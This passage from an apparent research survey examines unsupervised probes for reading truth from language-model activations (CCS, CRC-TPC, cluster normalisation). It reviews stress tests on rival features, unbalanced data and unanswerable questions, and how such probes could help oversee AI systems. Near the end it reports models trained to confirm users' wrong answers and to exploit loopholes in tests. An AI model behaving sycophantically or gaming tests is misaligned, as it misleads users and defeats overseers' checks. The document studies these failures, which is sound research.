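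The same reasoning applies to the added words. In a cluster that contains only "Banana" texts, the combination of word and answer has one value for every "positive" text and the opposite value for every "negative" text, so it is indistinguishable from the answer word and subtracting the averages removes it. Subtracting the averages also removes Alice's stated opinion if the clusters separate the prompts in which she says "positive" from those in which she says "negative". This works only if the rival feature is prominent enough in the averages to determine the clusters. If each cluster contains both words in equal numbers, the combination remains.

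Even with perfect clusters, some combinations of truth and the added word can remain after normalisation. Laurito and colleagues deliberately keep these as features related to knowledge, but they can still mislead a probe. For example, a direction for the XOR of truth and the added word would give the right answer for every "Banana" review and the wrong one for every "Shed" review. Normalisation does not remove this direction because its average is zero within each cluster. It would mislead the probe only if it were more prominent than truth.

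### Does the average contain the truth?

If the clusters separated questions by their right answers, normalisation would remove truth as well. Averaging the pairs is meant to prevent this. Let s be 1 if the right answer is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No", let t be the truth direction, and let c stand for everything that the two texts share. Leaving out the answer word, the activations are

φ(x⁺) = c + s·t
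φ(x⁻) = c − s·t

and their average is c. The truth term cancels, so the clustering algorithm cannot use it.

The cancellation is complete only if the model represents nothing about the right answer before it reads "Yes" or "No". A model that has already worked out the answer from the question may carry it in both texts, along another direction u:

φ(x⁺) = c + s·u + s·t
φ(x⁻) = c + s·u − s·t

The average is now c + s·u, which differs between questions whose answer is "Yes" and questions whose answer is "No".

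The second direction in Schouten and Bloem's polarity experiment tracks whether the unnegated claim is true. This property is the same for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", so averaging the two would preserve it. An average can therefore contain the answer, but the experiment doesn't show that the answer is prominent enough there to determine the clusters. The experiment also used statements with and without a negation, rather than questions followed by "Yes" or "No".

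The damage would depend on how one-sided the clusters are. If "Yes" is the right answer to every question in a cluster, subtracting the averages removes the average effect of truth along with that of the answer word. If "Yes" is right for 80% of the questions, the truth coordinates of the "Yes" texts change from 1 and −1 to 0.4 and −1.6 before any rescaling, as in the LEACE example. Sorting the reviews by Alice's opinion would create equally one-sided clusters if she were right 80% of the time.

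The experimental evidence on one-sided groups is mixed. Canavan and colleagues trained probes on mathematics solutions that were either all correct or all incorrect, using ordinary normalisation. CCS and CRC-TPC did much worse than usual when trained on correct solutions, as expected, but about as well as usual or better when trained on incorrect ones.

Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the average contains no information about knowledge. They believe this assumption holds in practice but may need further study. Their accuracy figures give no sign of widespread damage, but this is indirect evidence. A more direct test would be whether a supervised classifier trained on the pair averages can predict the right answers, but they do not report one.

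### Results on Mistral-7B

Laurito and colleagues repeated Farquhar and colleagues' experiments on Mistral-7B, using activations from three quarters of the way through the network. They trained on 70% of each data set and fitted fifty probes per condition. The table gives mean accuracy in percent. The first two rows are for film reviews, and the others are for CommonClaim, a set of true and false claims that includes common misconceptions.

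| Prompt | CCS | CCS with clusters | CRC-TPC | CRC-TPC with clusters | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word added | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion added | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| Claims, plain prompt | 66 | 65 | 66 | 66 | 81 |
| Claims, instructions to be careful | 73 | 74 | 79 | 79 | 81 |
| Claims, instructions given to a professor | 76 | 76 | 79 | 79 | 81 |

Clustering succeeds most clearly with the random words, where it closes 59% of the gap between CCS and the supervised probe and 70% of the corresponding gap for CRC-TPC. The top principal component of the displacements sorted the reviews by the added word before clustering and by sentiment afterwards.

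Laurito and colleagues normalised the test pairs in the ordinary way, because a new pair may not belong to any cluster found in training. This made the test stricter, since the probes had to work on activations that still contained the effect of the added word.

The results with Alice's opinion are harder to interpret. CCS gains 21 points and CRC-TPC gains one. Laurito and colleagues attribute the CCS gain to removing her opinion. But they also report that on Mistral-7B, only a few CCS probes predicted her opinion under ordinary normalisation, even though most were near chance on sentiment. Most of the failing probes must therefore have learned some other feature or a mixture of features. Clustering may have helped by removing other differences between the reviews, but the experiment does not show which ones.

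### Other models and weaker distractions

Laurito and colleagues also tested Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, Phi-2 and Phi-3, each at four depths. Clustering usually improved the unsupervised probes on these models too in the test with random words. The advantage was smaller in the test with Alice's opinion, where Phi-2's probes did worse with clustering. Laurito and colleagues suggest that Phi-2 may simply be less capable, but they did not test this.

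Her opinion often interfered with the probes on the other models, though less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. The size of the effect may therefore depend on the model, as it did in the original tests.

The DBpedia experiment with the anti-capitalist Alice, who answers wrongly about companies, did not replicate. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla had matched her answers, but on Mistral-7B most probes stayed accurate, a few were near chance, and none was systematically wrong about companies. CRC-TPC classified every text correctly, whether or not it concerned a company. Laurito and colleagues also could not reproduce the original result on two other models.

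They think size is the most likely reason, since Chinchilla has ten times as many parameters as Mistral-7B and may represent Alice's opinion more distinctly. But the smaller models did respond to her habit when asked directly. The table gives the accuracy of their direct answers in percent.

| Model | Companies, ordinary Alice | Companies, anti-capitalist Alice | Other topics, ordinary Alice | Other topics, anti-capitalist Alice |
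|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96 | 39 | 98 | 62 |
| Llama-3-8B | 97 | 17 | 98 | 53 |
| Phi-2 | 98 | 39 | 94 | 90 |

Llama-3-8B got 83% of the company questions wrong, so it must have represented Alice's habit well enough to imitate it. Size alone therefore doesn't fully explain the result. The habit affected the model's answers but was not the most prominent difference within the pairs, at least in the layers that Laurito and colleagues examined.

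The result is also encouraging for unsupervised probes. On Mistral-7B, direct answers about companies were right 39% of the time, while CRC-TPC recovered the correct topic every time with no clustering. However, the prompt asks what Alice says, so a wrong topic can be the right output even when the probe recovers the correct one.

### A test on mathematics problems

Canavan and colleagues tried cluster normalisation in one of their 2026 stress tests. The prompt contained a mathematics problem, two solutions and a professor's answer that matched one of the solutions at random. With either CCS or CRC-TPC, cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve accuracy over ordinary normalisation. They did not test cluster normalisation on their other data sets.

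The difference between the prompts may explain it, although Canavan and colleagues do not report what the clusters contained. In the film reviews, Alice's opinion is one of two fixed sentences, which divides the prompts into two groups. In the mathematics problems, the professor's answer is a different number each time. The clusters could separate these prompts by which solution the professor supports only if they reflected how that number compares with the two solutions. The problems also differ in many other ways that could determine the clusters.

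### Simulated characters

Laurito and colleagues say that cluster normalisation does not help distinguish what a model knows from what a character it simulates knows. They used the CommonClaim prompts to illustrate this limit, following Farquhar and colleagues' argument about prompt wording. The unsupervised probes did better with instructions than with the plain prompt, and clustering changed no result by more than a point. They chose CommonClaim because they considered many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous. When they repeated the test on TruthfulQA, accuracy varied too much between probes to support a conclusion.

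The supervised results suggest that the instructions may only have made the truth more prominent, which is a less troubling explanation for the effect of wording. With labels, accuracy was 81% under all three prompts, so the instructions did not make the truth more accessible to a linear probe. CRC-TPC also did as well with the instructions alone as with the professor prompt, so simulating an expert is unlikely to have caused its gain.

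The limit remains because a simulated expert's belief may not appear in the prompt as a sentence that clustering can pick up. To remove that belief, the clusters would have to separate questions by what the expert would answer. If the expert is usually right, this would nearly separate them by the right answer, and normalising within the clusters would also remove much of the information about truth.

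## Software libraries and the labels that unsupervised comparisons use

Anyone who tests an unsupervised probe has to choose a layer, a token, a set of prompt templates and a way to score a question, as well as a target and a normalisation, and has to determine which end of the direction means "true". Software packages set some of these by default, and researchers often use labels to choose others. Several of these choices have changed accuracy by far more than the one or two points that separate CCS from CRC-TPC on average.

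### The elk and ccs packages

The most general software for these methods began at EleutherAI as a Python package called elk, short for "eliciting latent knowledge". The installable version, EleutherAI's *eleuther-elk* (2023), had two releases, in March and July of that year. In September EleutherAI opened a second repository, *ccs*, with nearly identical instructions except that the commands begin with "ccs". In December Laurito and colleagues submitted a paper on the software, titled *elk*, to the *Journal of Open Source Software*, which published it in October 2025 as *CCS-Lib*. Its 17 authors include Nora Belrose and Alex Mallen of EleutherAI, and the research group Cadenza Labs hosts the published code. Because elk and CCS-Lib are versions of the same library, agreement between them would not be independent confirmation.

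A single command runs a whole experiment. The user names a model and a data set from Hugging Face, a website that hosts both. The program downloads them, puts the questions into prompt templates, records the activations, trains a probe on each layer and tests it on held-out examples. It also trains a supervised logistic regression for comparison. It stores the activations on disk, so the user can try another target without running the model again. Other commands repeat the experiment across several models and data sets, or test a finished probe on new data. For an early release, EleutherAI took the templates from promptsource, a public collection of prompts.

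The library's default probe is VINC, but users can select CCS in its original form or a revised one. The revised form replaces the original optimiser with L-BFGS, which trains faster. It also applies Platt scaling, which multiplies the score by a learned number, adds another, and applies the sigmoid. If high scores go with false statements, the multiplier becomes negative, which reverses the scores so that high ones indicate truth. Fitting these two numbers requires labels, so the revised form is not fully unsupervised.

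It is unclear how actively anyone maintains the library. As of April 2026, EleutherAI had not archived elk, and its GitHub page listed an update of unspecified size, but the last numbered release dates from July 2023. CCS-Lib is the more recent version and has been peer-reviewed, so it is the better place to start.

Burns et al., Fry et al., and Canavan et al. released code for their own experiments. EleutherAI released code for VINC-S, and its *elk-generalization* repository contains code for the 96 quirky models. Laurito et al. note that such code is usually meant to demonstrate one paper's results, which makes it harder to compare methods under the same conditions.

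### Choices that can outweigh the target

In each row of the table, the target stays the same and something else changes. Most of the figures come from experiments described earlier.

| What changes | Method and test | One choice | Another choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the model | CCS, UnifiedQA on BoolQ | Encoder: 52% | Decoder: 98% |
| Token | CRC-TPC, Llama-2-7B on cities | Answer: 99% | Period after it: 51% |
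| Templates | CRC-TPC, Mistral 7B on quirky tasks | One: 59% of the gap | Mixture: 6% of the gap |
| Random start | CCS, Llama-2-7B on SNLI | Worst of thirty: 49% | Best of thirty: 90% |
| Training data | CCS, T0, average over ten data sets | Each set alone: 77.6% | All sets together: 84.8% |

These are some of the largest effects, and a choice that helps in one case may do nothing in another. In the 2022 tests, training on all the data sets together raised accuracy by seven points on T0, but by an average of only 0.3 points on the other five models.

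When Burns and colleagues used encoder activations, they gave both the question and the proposed answer to the encoder. When they used decoder activations, they gave the question to the encoder and the answer to the decoder. Switching between encoder and decoder activations therefore changes both the text each part of the model receives and the activations the probe uses.

Burns and colleagues trained on all the templates for a data set at once but normalised the activations for each template separately. This removes the average effect of each template along with that of the answer word. Normalising all the templates together would leave differences between them that the search could detect.

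In the 2022 paper, CCS beats direct answers by four points (71.2% against 67.2%) after an adjustment that makes each model answer "Yes" and "No" equally often. Without the adjustment, direct answers reach only 62.8%, and the lead more than doubles. The supervised classifier, which reached 83.7%, had the advantage of labels, but it also received the two activations of a pair as separate inputs and could weight them differently, whereas CCS applies one direction to both. This difference in form may explain some of the gap between them.

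*Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, 2023) added another baseline to the 2022 experiments, early exit, which reads a prediction from an intermediate layer as if that layer were the last. This helps separate the benefit of CCS from the benefit of looking at an earlier layer, where a misleading context may have had less influence.

### Scoring a pair instead of a text

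A probe can score a single text, or it can score a question by the difference between its scores for the "Yes" and "No" texts. The difference can give the right answer to every question even if the probe accepts both texts or rejects both texts in each pair, and so classifies only half of the single texts correctly.

EleutherAI always evaluated VINC-S on such differences, averaged over all the paraphrases of a question. If three wordings have differences of 0.9, 0.6 and −0.3, the average is 0.4 and the answer is "Yes", although the third wording alone would have given "No". EleutherAI reports that combining scores like this has a large effect on performance, and that at least taking the difference is often necessary for good results. Accuracy measured this way is weak evidence of how well the same probe would judge a single sentence in ordinary text. To use the difference there, one would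 have to write the opposite sentence and run the model on that too.

The number of random starts and the rule for choosing among them also affect a comparison. Choosing the run with the lowest loss needs no labels, but reporting the most accurate run does. Small test sets also add noise. With 400 test questions, as in many of these experiments, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is 2.5 percentage points, larger than many of the differences between targets.

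### What choosing the better sign does to a score

Unsupervised comparisons most often use labels to choose a probe's sign, which determines which side of its output counts as true. Burns and colleagues reported the higher of the two possible test accuracies, which raises the average score even of a probe that guesses at random.

A probe that guesses at random on ten yes-no questions gets five right on average. If it gets only three right, reversing its answers gives seven, and the reported accuracy is 70%. The table lists the possible results.

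| Right answers before choosing the sign | Reported accuracy | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 24.6% |
| 4 or 6 | 60% | 41.0% |
| 3 or 7 | 70% | 23.4% |
| 2 or 8 | 80% | 8.8% |
| 1 or 9 | 90% | 2.0% |
| 0 or 10 | 100% | 0.2% |

The average reported accuracy is 62.3%, and more than a third of such probes score 70% or higher.

For coin tosses, this effect shrinks as the test grows, and with 400 questions the average would be only about 52%. Random directions in a model's activations averaged 63.9% on tests of that size in Fry and colleagues' comparison. A random draw is as likely to produce a direction as its opposite, and if one has an accuracy of 70%, the other has 30%. With random signs, the average would therefore be 50%, so the other 13.9 points all come from choosing the better sign. Many directions are somewhat correlated with the right answers, positively or negatively, and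 choosing the better sign makes either kind of correlation raise the measured accuracy.

Random directions are therefore a better baseline than 50%. CCS averaged 71.1% in the same comparison, 21 points above guessing but only seven above random directions. Canavan and colleagues, who choose the sign that gives the higher AUROC, include a random probe partly for this reason.

Choosing the sign on the test set can also hide the failure that matters most, a probe that reverses in a new context. In Jayabahu's game, a late-layer probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. If the sign had been chosen on the rival trials, the reported AUROC would have been 0.994. Mallen and colleagues avoid this by fixing the sign on validation data from the training contexts, so a probe that reverses in Bob's contexts scores below 0.5.

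Choosing a probe's sign takes very few labels if the probe is accurate. With a 90% accurate probe, one labelled question gives the right sign 90% of the time, and a majority of three gives it 97% of the time. With a 60% accurate probe, a majority of three gives the right sign only 65% of the time. Reporting accuracy under the better sign on a large test set therefore overstates the performance of weak probes most, because their users would have the most trouble finding that sign.

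### A sign rule without labels

Burns and colleagues' rule uses the logic of "and" and "or" to identify which group is false without labels. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" in group 1 and "Ice sinks in water" in group 2. If the grouping is right, exactly one of the two statements is true, though the probe does not show which. Joining them with "and" therefore makes a false statement, and joining them with "or" makes a true one. If the probe puts the "and" statement in group 2 and the "or" statement in group 1, then group 2 is the false group.

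If both compounds land in the same group, the probe has made a mistake somewhere, and that pair of statements cannot determine the sign. One can repeat the procedure with many pairs and take the majority result.

Every "and" statement built this way is false, so normalising these statements alone would remove the average effect of truth as well as the average effect of the answer word. Mixing in an equal number of "or" statements, which are all true, would avoid this.

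Burns and colleagues did not use the rule in their own evaluations, but Bashkansky and colleagues later used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised. Even a successful rule would only determine which end of the direction means "true". What people would say also tends to follow the logic of "and" and "or", so the rule could give the correct sign to a direction that tracks what people would say (a human simulator) without showing that the direction doesn't track truth.

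### Labels for settings and data

Labels enter at several other points, often before training begins.

| Decision | Where | How labels settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight λ | Fry and colleagues | Grid search for the highest accuracy on training examples |
| Sign | EleutherAI, VINC-S | AUROC on labelled examples |
| Layer | Mallen and colleagues; EleutherAI | AUROC on validation data, in the contexts used for training |
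| Layer | Canavan and colleagues | Best CCS performance on unmodified GSM8K |
| Template | Burns and colleagues, tests with few pairs | Highest accuracy of the model's direct answers |
| Balance of answers | Burns and colleagues | Equal numbers of each right answer |

The midpoint-displacement loss, with λ tuned using labels, beat CCS by 4.5 points. PCA, which has no λ to tune, beat CCS by 2.0 points, so tuning λ with labels added about 2.5 points.

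Burns and colleagues found that CCS sometimes needs only one unlabelled pair, but they trained these probes on the template with which the model already answered most accurately. Identifying that template requires labels.

Balancing the answers is easy to overlook because it happens while the data set is being put together. Angsten and Hays (2023) pointed out in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* that every training set in the 2022 experiments was balanced this way. Balancing requires knowing the answers, so it can't be done with questions that nobody can answer.

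Labels can also enter a comparison through the model. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa and DeBERTa on MNLI, a labelled data set about whether one sentence follows from another, so that the models could answer questions directly. They then ran CCS on the fine-tuned models. They say CCS doesn't need the fine-tuning, and their test on a DeBERTa model without it supports this, but their main results for RoBERTa and DeBERTa come from the fine-tuned models.

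Mallen and colleagues draw their labels from contexts where the model is truthful, and a person supervising an AI system might well have labels for easy questions of that kind. Using labels from the test set is more serious, because the methods are meant for questions where such labels do not exist. A comparison can also be unfair if the labels help only one method. Canavan and colleagues read every linear probe at the layer where CCS works best, which may put PCA at a disadvantage.

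The experiments were mainly meant to test whether unsupervised methods fail, and using labels to choose the layer and sign makes a failure more convincing. The layer suited CCS on ordinary mathematics problems, and the sign was the better of the two possible signs, so a poor result is hard to blame on either choice. But the best layer for ordinary problems may not be the best when the prompt contains an opinion. Wang and colleagues found that a user's claim overrides the model's knowledge mainly in deeper layers, so the opinion might have affected CCS less at an earlier layer.

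## Tests with salient rival features, unbalanced data and unanswerable questions

Most of the data sets on which unsupervised methods do well share three convenient properties: no other feature is more prominent than truth, about half of the claims are true, and every claim is either right or wrong. In 2026 Canavan and colleagues published data sets that each lack one of these properties. Their paper, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, concludes that no method they tested does reliably well on any of them.

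In earlier work that raised doubts about the standard data sets, Shrivastava and colleagues, the same team, found that very simple techniques came close to training on correct labels. They concluded that closing most of the gap with such training on GSM8K or Alpaca is "not a very high bar", at least when the comparison uses fewer than 3,000 correct labels. A good result on these data sets does not show how a method would handle a feature that competes with truth.

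### What the study compares

Canavan and colleagues imagine a user who has hard questions without labels, much easier questions with labels, and a pretrained model with no further training as an assistant. The user does not know which rival features the hard questions contain, how many of the claims are true, or which have a definite answer. The methods differ in which of the two sets they use.

| Method | Unlabelled hard questions | Labelled easy questions | How it scores a claim |
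|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | No | No | Log-probability of the positive answer minus that of the negative one |
| Bootstrapped prompting | Yes | No | The same, after examples that the model labelled in earlier rounds |
| Random probe | No | No | Displacement along a random direction |
| CCS and CRC-TPC | Yes | No | Displacement along the direction each method finds |
| Easy-to-hard probe | No | Yes | Displacement along a direction fitted to the easy labels |
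| Hybrid | Yes | Yes | Displacement along a direction that minimises the CCS loss on hard questions plus a supervised loss on easy ones |
| Consensus ensemble | Yes | No | Sum of many probes, with signs set by agreement among them |
| Ensemble weighted by easy labels | For principal components only | Yes | Sum of many probes, with more weight on those that do well on easy questions |

The easy questions are statements that one number is larger than another. In preliminary tests, adding other simple data sets made little difference. Supervised probes and prompts with correctly labelled examples provide an upper limit for comparison.

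Canavan and colleagues used two Llama 3.1 models. They used the 8-billion-parameter model for the tests with rival features and for unbalanced mathematics data, the 70-billion-parameter model for unanswerable questions, and both for unbalanced data about computer commands. The models had to judge each claim without first reasoning in writing.

### A professor's answer, punctuation and tense

The first test uses GSM8K math problems with solutions that Wen and colleagues had sampled from language models. Each prompt contains a correct and an incorrect solution, followed by the claim that the first solution is more correct than the second. One text in each contrast pair ends in "True" and the other in "False".

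Canavan and colleagues then made one of the two solutions, chosen at random, stand out. In one version, the prompt includes a remark that a professor gave the same answer as that solution. In another, the solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops. In the last, the solution is written in the past or future tense instead of the present.

The professor's answer lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. With punctuation, most methods stayed within 5 points of their accuracy on the unmodified problems, and with tense, most stayed within 2.

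A method that always followed the professor would be right half the time, so a loss of 10 points is a partial failure. A method that drops from 80% to 70% accuracy could be following the professor on a third of the problems and working normally on the rest. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, probes on Chinchilla followed Alice's opinion almost entirely.

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's answer does more damage because it is more salient to the model. This is plausible, but they infer the salience from the damage and do not measure it separately. Relevance could also explain the pattern, because a professor's answer is normally evidence about which solution is right and an exclamation mark is not. A small model that cannot solve the problem has good reason to rely on the professor, since the prompt doesn't indicate that the professor is right only half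 the time.

The prompt's wording is also ambiguous. The speaker admits to being unsure, mentions the professor, and ends with "I think this claim is", so the professor's view may be the best prediction of what the speaker thinks. The Alice prompts had a similar ambiguity. Either way, the result is a failure for someone who wants to know which solution is correct, but it does not show that the probes ignored the model's own assessment. Measuring how much of the variance in the displacements each feature explains would help to separate salience from relevance, as would attributing the answer to someone known to be unreliable.

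### Political leaning and toxicity

The experimenters inserted the rival feature in the mathematics test, but the next two data sets already contain one, which makes them more realistic. LIAR consists of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, with one label for factual correctness and another for political stance. The two labels are uncorrelated, so a method that sorts statements purely by stance will classify their factual correctness accurately half the time.

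Canavan and colleagues tested the same statements with two prompts, one claiming that the statement is politically left-wing and the other that it is factually correct. With the first prompt, every method's predictions matched political stance better than correctness, as they should. With the second, every method's predictions still matched stance better, except those of ensembles of principal components.

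The other data set, Civil Comments, contains readers' comments from a news site, labeled for several kinds of incivility. When the claim was that a comment is toxic, the methods tracked toxicity. When the claim was that it is sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting tracked toxicity about as closely as sexual explicitness, or more closely.

The prompt in these tests named the property that the experimenters wanted. The targets of CCS and CRC-TPC don't include the meaning of the question, so the wording of a claim can help these methods only by changing the activations. Here the change was apparently too small to make the requested property the most prominent one.

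Neither exception worked on both data sets. Ensembles of principal components avoided political stance on LIAR but not toxicity on Civil Comments, and bootstrapping did the reverse. Without labels, a user could not have known which method to use on which data set.

On LIAR, the ensembles' success suggests that the activations contain at least some information about correctness outside the direction that CRC-TPC selects. Still, an 8-billion-parameter model probably lacks the information needed to judge whether many of the politicians' claims are accurate, while political stance is easier to recognise from the wording alone.

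Bootstrapping builds on the model's direct answers, so later rounds should strengthen whichever property those answers lean towards, whether it is the requested one or a rival. This may be why the same procedure succeeded on Civil Comments and failed on LIAR, though Canavan and colleagues do not test this explanation.

### Training sets with only one kind of claim

Someone looking for rare misconduct by an AI system would have mostly, or perhaps only, examples of acceptable behaviour. This is a problem for methods that normalise the "Yes" and "No" activations separately.

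Suppose true texts lie at 1 and false texts at −1 along the truth direction. If every training claim is false, the "Yes" texts average −1 and the "No" texts average 1, so subtracting each group's average removes the difference between true and false texts along with the effect of the answer word. If a share q of the claims is true, the variance left along the truth direction is 4q(1 − q).

| True claims in the training set | Variance left along the truth direction |
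|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0 |

The formula is symmetric, so training only on true claims should be as harmful as training only on false ones. On GSM8K, however, only training on correct solutions harmed CCS and CRC-TPC. Canavan and colleagues call the good results with incorrect solutions surprising but do not explain them.

One possible explanation is that the model represents correctness by degrees. A wrong solution may contain one slip in the last line or make no sense from the beginning. If the truth coordinates of the wrong solutions range from −1.5 to −0.5, subtracting their average leaves values from −0.5 to 0.5, so a search can still find the direction. Correct solutions may vary less. Comparing the spread of correct and wrong solutions along a supervised truth direction would test this.

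A direction found in this way can work on new questions even though the training averages are wrong for them, because subtracting those averages shifts every displacement by the same constant and leaves the ranking unchanged. With averages of −1 and 1, a true claim has a displacement of 4 and a false one 0, instead of the 2 and −2 that balanced training data would have given. Unbalanced data is therefore mainly a problem for finding the direction, although it also makes zero a poor threshold.

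The second test of imbalance used sequences of ten computer commands. The training set was 50%, 99% or 100% safe, and the methods had to rank safe sequences above malicious ones. With 99% or 100% safe examples, no method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe, which reached 0.87 on the larger model. On the smaller model it reached only 0.67, less than the 0.75 that CCS could achieve with balanced data. The easy-to-hard probe is never trained on the command data, so the imbalance cannot affect it.

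In a forum post about the study, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues report that performance was already low with balanced data because of salient features such as answer length.

The composition of the data also makes high scores hard to interpret. A weaker language model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones. If the test set has the same proportions, a detector that recognised only the weaker model's commands would have an AUROC of 0.58 + ½ × 0.42 = 0.79. The score of 0.87 is above this, but some of it could come from recognising the author of a command instead of its purpose.

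Canavan and colleagues mention a possible remedy for imbalance, which is to label the training examples roughly by prompting the model directly, then resample them so that each label is equally common. But if the rough labels follow political stance, resampling will balance the stances without correcting the imbalance between true and false examples.

### Questions without a right answer

For the last test, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with claims about what governments should do, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method should give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones, and intermediate scores to the political claims. They used AUROC to measure how well the scores separated correct from incorrect solutions, and a quantity they call relative confidence to measure whether the political claims scored in between.

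Let G be the scores for mathematics and P the scores for politics, with averages μ_G and μ_P. Mixing the two sets in equal proportions gives a combined set X with the variance

Var(X) = ½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²

Relative confidence is the share of this variance that comes from differences among the mathematics scores:

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

In the following examples, half of the mathematics scores are 1 and half are −1.

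| Scores for political claims | Relative confidence |
|---|---|
| All 0 | 1.00 |
| Half 0.5, half −0.5 | 0.80 |
| Half 1, half −1 | 0.50 |
| All 3 | 0.18 |

The third row represents a method that is as confident about politics as about mathematics, and the last row represents one that has mainly learned to tell the two subjects apart. Both get a low value, so only the scores themselves show which problem a method has.

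Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics problems. If the two averages are equal, a value below 60% means the standard deviation of the political scores is more than 82% as large as that of the mathematics scores.

Canavan and colleagues give an example of each kind of failure. CCS separated mathematics from politics. Bootstrapped prompting ranked the solutions well but was overconfident about the political claims and labelled all the politically liberal answers as correct. An ensemble of principal components weighted by easy labels did less well on the mathematics.

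A supervised probe trained to output 0.5 for political claims did well. The activations therefore contain the information needed to distinguish political claims from others, but training the probe this way requires knowing in advance which questions have no answer.

The poor result for CCS is unsurprising, because its confidence term penalises outputs of 0.5 whether or not the question has an answer. CRC-TPC also favours directions along which the scores are spread out, so neither target rewards appropriate uncertainty.

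This is still the least realistic of the tests. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the large difference between mathematics and politics gave some methods an easy distinction to learn. Political claims are also an imperfect substitute for questions that are too hard for the model to answer, because a model may represent a definite view on gun laws but not know how to solve a difficult problem. Mixing easy mathematics problems with ones beyond the model's ability would avoid both flaws.

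### Adding labels from easy questions

Canavan and colleagues tried two general remedies, separately and together. The first adds labels from easy questions, which might exclude features unrelated to truth. The second combines many probes, since one of them might track truth even if the most prominent feature is something else.

There was some reason to expect easy labels alone to be enough. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) reports that models trained on easy data recover 70% to 100% of the gap between an unsupervised baseline and training on hard data. But the recovery may decline when the difference in difficulty is large enough, and number comparisons are very far from political facts.

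Differences other than difficulty also matter. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained supervised probes on five kinds of ordinary truths: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on answers that the model had changed to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the data, including these sycophantic answers, did well on every kind. So a single direction can work for both ordinary truths and sycophantic answers, but probes trained only on labels for ordinary truths do not find it.

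Training a model as an assistant seems to make the problem worse. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on four of the ordinary kinds of truth reached 0.74 on sycophantic answers in pretrained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the corresponding chat models. The stress tests used pretrained models, so easy-to-hard probes might do worse on the assistants that people use.

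The choice of layer matters too. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on the simplest factual statements were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. Between layers 4 and 10, however, they nearly always ranked false negated statements above true ones, a problem that disappeared in the middle layers. The stress tests used the layer that suited CCS, which may not be the best layer for a probe trained on number comparisons.

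The hybrid method trains one probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on hard questions and a supervised loss on easy ones. It can fail when a rival feature appears only in the hard questions. Suppose the truth coordinate is 1 or −1 on every question, and agreement with a professor is 3 or −3 on the hard questions and 0 on the easy ones, where no professor appears. A probe that adds the two coordinates gets every easy question right. On the hard questions its scores are 4, 2, −2 and −4, so its answer always matches the professor's, and its outputs are confident enough to keep the CCS loss low. The easy labels force the probe to use the truth coordinate but don't stop it from also using agreement with the professor, because that coordinate is 0 on every easy question.

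That would require the easy questions to include professors who are sometimes wrong. This agrees with Jayabahu's results, in which a truth probe stopped inverting once its labelled training data included untruthful contexts. But adding such examples works only for rival features that someone has thought of.

### Combining many probes

Each ensemble combines 128 or 256 probes, which are either random or the leading principal components. In the unsupervised version, Canavan and colleagues add the probes one by one. A probe gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the training examples and −1 otherwise, so that the probes don't cancel out.

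Agreement among random probes is likely to favour the most prominent feature. With the coordinates from the last example, a random direction in the plane of truth and agreement separates statements by whether they agree with the professor if its weight on agreement is more than a third of its weight on truth, ignoring signs. About 80% of directions in the plane meet this condition. Matching the signs of these probes makes them reinforce one another, so the ensemble also separates statements by agreement with the professor.

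The vote is less informative with principal components, because their scores on the training displacements are uncorrelated by construction and two components may agree on only about half of the examples. A component's sign can then depend on small irregularities in the data, which makes it hard to attribute the success on LIAR to consensus about the truth.

The other version weights each probe by its AUROC on the easy questions. The weights are proportional to e^(AUROC/0.1), so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one at chance (0.5). But if one probe out of 128 reaches 0.9 and the rest are at 0.5, that probe receives only 30% of the total weight. A probe with an AUROC of 0.1 would be as informative as one at 0.9 if its sign were reversed, but the formula gives it almost no weight.

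The weights also don't correct for differences in scale, so a component with very large projections can dominate the sum even if its weight is modest. Canavan and colleagues therefore tried giving all the probes' scores the same variance, but this worsened performance on the problems with the professor's answer.

The remedies helped in some cases but solved none of the three problems. The clearest success was on LIAR, where ensembles of principal components avoided the rival feature, but these ensembles failed on Civil Comments. No ensemble or hybrid reached a relative confidence of 60% on the unanswerable questions.

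### What the tests leave out

Canavan and colleagues call their range of methods representative but not exhaustive. They did not test methods that fine-tune the model, more sophisticated consistency requirements, or models that deliberately interfere with the search. The findings come from one team and one family of models, and there seems to be no independent replication.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) suggests that fine-tuning for consistency would not solve the problem of stated opinions. Africa and Mani applied seven such methods to models they had first trained to misbehave in specific ways. One group had learned to confirm users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. Training for consistency made these models less sycophantic in only 25% of 174 runs. It reduced other faults more often, including the tendency to exploit loopholes in tests, which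 fell in 63% of runs.

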